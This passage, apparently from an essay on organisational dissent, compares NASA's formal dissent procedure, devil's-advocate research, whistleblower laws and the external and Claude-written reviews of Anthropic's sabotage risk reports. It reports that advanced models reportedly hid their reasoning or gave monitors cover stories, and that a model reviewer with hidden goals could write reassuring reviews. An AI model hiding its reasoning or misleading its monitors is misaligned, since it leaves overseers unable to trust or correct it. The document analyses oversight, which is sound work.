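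Even modest fear among staff can keep an organisation from hearing warnings. Suppose that five people notice a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of speaking up. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If seeing a colleague lose a promotion after dissenting lowers each person's chance to 5%, the chance that anyone speaks up falls to 23%.

### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA wrote a dissent procedure into its project rules after the Columbia accident. Team members can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. The manager gives the dissenter a written decision, which also goes into the project record. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied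 can appeal level by level, as far as NASA's administrator. In urgent cases, the two sides can present their arguments orally and write them down afterwards.

Several of these rules address earlier failures. Because both sides write the document, nobody can reduce "a lot of uncertainty" to "no threat" as the warning moves up the hierarchy. If two levels had been notified, the shuttle programme manager would have known about Thiokol's objection. The oral version can work on the night before a launch, when the NRC's procedure would be far too slow. However, the joint document burdens a junior engineer, who has to get more powerful opponents to agree on a statement of the facts.

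In the best-known dissent, in June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, both recorded a "no-go" for the next flight of the shuttle Discovery. They wanted NASA to redesign some of the foam on the fuel tank first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to fly. The two men did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't show that they were wrong. The procedure worked, since Griffin knew who disagreed and why, and took responsibility for the decision. But Scolese and O'Connor were among the most senior people at NASA, so they needed less protection than more junior staff who might use it.

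NASA doesn't seem to publish regular figures on how many people formally dissent or what happens to them. The procedure also hasn't solved the wider problem. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures on a 2024 test flight, and its two astronauts had to wait months for another ride home. NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, criticised leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware.

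### Appointed critics and real ones

An organisation that worries its staff won't voice disagreement can assign someone to argue the opposing view. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a real dissenter in small groups discussing a personal injury case. In some groups, one member sincerely held a minority view. In others, the experimenters assigned a member to argue that view. They used three versions of the assigned role, which differed in what the group knew about the person's own opinion.

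The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three devil's advocates. One of those advocates actually held the view they argued, so being assigned the role seems to have weakened the effect. In a related experiment, the researchers found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. People may feel they have considered the other side once someone has been assigned to argue it.

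Defenders of appointed critics instead compare having one with having no critic at all. David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan found in 1986 that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations on a business case than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the result. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments also favoured devil's advocacy over unchallenged expert advice. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues compared appointed critics with real disagreement in 2002 and found that real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for evidence that supported their preference.

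These results are compatible. A real dissenter is better, but an organisation can't ensure that one will appear when needed, and an appointed critic runs less personal risk. The experiments were all short, and ideas about a lawsuit are weak evidence of whether a safety team will find a hidden fault. Betts's objection, that official criticism becomes a ritual, applies most to people who argue a case they neither chose nor investigated. A company can instead appoint people who are already sceptical, give them access to the evidence, and let them decide what to criticise.

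### Reviews beside the risk report

Anthropic tried something like this in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful goals of their own, and rated the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one from METR and one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety case.

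Both reviews agreed with the rating but disputed some of the reasoning. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not accept every criticism and were publishing with some disagreements unresolved instead of waiting for consensus. Readers could therefore see the rating and the objections together. The internal reviewers had seen the redacted passages, and Anthropic (2025) noted that its wider technical staff could see them too.

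The *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR, the external reviewer, gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked it to let employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

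METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that no one had reported a breach related to sabotage. That answer rules out little, since an employee could think the risk rating too low without alleging that anyone broke a policy. Private conversations with staff would reveal more. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact people privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by publication.

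An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. For two reports in 2026, METR published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. Publishing the original lets readers see what the reviewers thought before they revised it, as publishing first answers does for a survey.

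### Who can stop a review

Anthropic checked the 2025 review under a nondisclosure agreement before METR could publish it. METR understood informally that the check was meant to catch confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later stated explicitly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions.

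Anthropic has allowed severe criticism to be published. Reviewing the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Still, a veto can affect what reviewers are willing to write even if it is never used, and outsiders might not learn of a review that the company had blocked.

The terms changed in autumn 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

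That power is less dangerous if readers know when the company has used it. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research, whereas Anthropic judged that its research had sped up significantly but that the pace had not yet doubled.

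But nobody at Anthropic has to act on such a disagreement. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, can ask for an external review of a risk report. thezvi noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report and argued that it should at least do so next time.

### A review written by Claude

The August 2026 Risk Report also contained a review by one of the models it assessed. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or excessively redacted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes.

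Claude called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, and made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data, although the report relied on that system.
- Anthropic had redacted all of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a general description.

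Anthropic called the criticisms fair and answered the reviewer. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but readers of the published report got the criticisms without that detail.

Claude's review also revealed the dispute among senior staff over raising the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain. The company kept the higher rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Readers still don't have the losing side's reasons, so they can't judge them the way readers of the Iraq estimate could judge the State Department's.

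Claude began by declaring its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. If Mythos 5 had hidden harmful goals, it would have a reason to write a reassuring review, and a few fair criticisms would make the reassurance more believable. A model without such goals could still share the assessed models' blind spots, because the same developer trained them in similar ways. Anthropic also wrote the reviewer's instructions, controlled its access and decided what to publish. A human employee has conflicts too, including a salary and often shares, but can resign or go to a regulator.

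The arrangement is useful for the narrower task of comparing a 186-page report with far more internal material than a person could read in a day. People can then verify each discrepancy the model finds, which makes its criticisms more useful than its praise. Running the same search with another company's model, or under METR's control, would reduce the conflict of interest. Developers should also tell staff which channels the model reads. Employees who expect a machine to report their arguments may stop arguing in writing, and the record would then lack the disagreement that the review was meant to find.

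### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and advises on whether safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive details. They can also raise concerns about breaches of the framework or how OpenAI applies it, and the company promises to track and investigate those concerns. Its separate Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, describes the channels, including an anonymous hotline.

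These rules help staff dispute a verdict by letting them see the evidence behind it. But the framework sets no deadline for replying to a concern and doesn't promise the employee a reasoned answer. An expert tester who thought a model felt slightly off could report it and hear nothing before the launch.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework names internal councils that review risks and safeguards, but it describes no procedure for an employee who disagrees with them. Google's general code of conduct does forbid retaliation. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, among seven leading companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

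OpenAI published its policy after a dispute over whether departing employees could criticise the company. In May 2024, journalists revealed that employees who refused to sign a promise not to do so risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

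### The employees who spoke to Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared they would put profit first.

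An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility starts in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It pointed to a recent delay in training a model while it improved security. Both companies addressed the policy question, but neither said who would consider an employee's objection to a particular model, or by when.

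"Many" could mean 5% of the relevant staff or 80%. Two dozen sources can't show which, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter, while others may share the worry and keep quiet. Some senior staff are also concerned. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who had publicly endorsed a warning from the company's chief executive that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

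If most of the people who know these models think they are unsafe to release, an aggregation rule that protects minority signals would not help them. They would be more like Thiokol's engineers, who outnumbered the managers but had no vote. A developer could check whether this is the case by surveying everyone who works with a model before each release and showing the board the full spread of answers. If a majority opposes release, whoever overrules them should have to explain why in writing.

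### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that train the largest models if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish these employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a breach of the act or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway.

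Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. This partial duty to answer prevents a report from going unanswered, but a company could comply by writing "still under review" every month.

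The act also leaves out many people and many warnings. It doesn't cover contractors, who do much of the red-teaming and rating. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. An attack on the scale of Tumbler Ridge would fall below that threshold, as would a model that flatters people. Other Californian law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but releasing a worrying model may be legal.

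The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employers with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. If someone suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press. The Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports directly since November 2025.

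OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Under the code, they should encourage staff to challenge decisions about serious risks, tell staff about the whistleblowing policy every year, and not retaliate against anyone who gives information to the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to produce safety plans and incident reports, but whistleblowers must rely mainly on the state's general employment law for protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors nationwide and protect people who report security weaknesses as well as breaches of law.

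| Procedure | Who can use it | What the person gets back | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing opinion | Employees and contractors | A decision with reasons, and an appeal | Target of 11–21 business days |
| NASA formal dissent | Project staff | A written decision, and appeals up to the administrator | No fixed limit |
| SB 53 internal channel | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Updates on the investigation | Every month |
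| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Feedback on action taken or planned | Three months |

The laws protect dissenting staff better than the two agencies' procedures do, because a court can enforce the laws. But the laws deal with breaches and grave dangers, and most disagreements about a release are about how to weigh ambiguous evidence. The agencies' procedures handle that kind of dispute, so an AI developer needs both.

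### A reply before the launch

A developer could adapt NASA's urgent procedure to a release that is days away. The dissenter writes one page giving the observation, the feared harm and the check that would help settle the matter. The page goes to a named person outside the product team who can order that check. This person replies in writing within two working days, saying what the company will do, why, and what evidence would change the decision. If the dissenter is still unconvinced, the page and the reply go unedited to the board's safety committee.

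Someone also has to decide what happens if no reply comes. The developer can hold the launch until an executive reads the dissenter's one-page objection and signs a reply, which may be "no". If the launch could go ahead without a reply, a busy manager could override the dissenter by not answering. The hold doesn't give the dissenter a veto, because an executive who wants to ship can end it at any time by replying.

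In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could have used such a page to ask for a sycophancy test. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees who wanted to call the police could have required a manager to write down what new evidence would justify a call. The replies might not have changed the outcome in either case, but each would have given someone a threshold to watch.

Staff could flood this channel too, or use it to fight over budgets. Twenty dissents a year that each took two people two days would take 80 working days in total, which a company with thousands of staff could easily spare. With 2,000 a year, it would have to group similar dissents and rank them by the evidence they contain. If it received none in a year, it should check whether the channel was still working, as it would with a classifier that had stopped flagging anything.

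The developer also needs to track what happens to dissenters. Suppose 10% of staff normally get a poor performance rating and retaliation raises that to 30%. Among ten dissenters in one year, three or more would get poor ratings by chance about 7% of the time, and even with retaliation, fewer than three would get them 38% of the time. Retaliation would be much easier to detect over five years with 50 dissenters, when ten or more poor ratings would occur about 2% of the time by chance and 96% of the time with retaliation. Someone outside the managers' chain, such as a board member or an external evaluator, should keep these figures, because the managers who give the ratings are the ones being examined.
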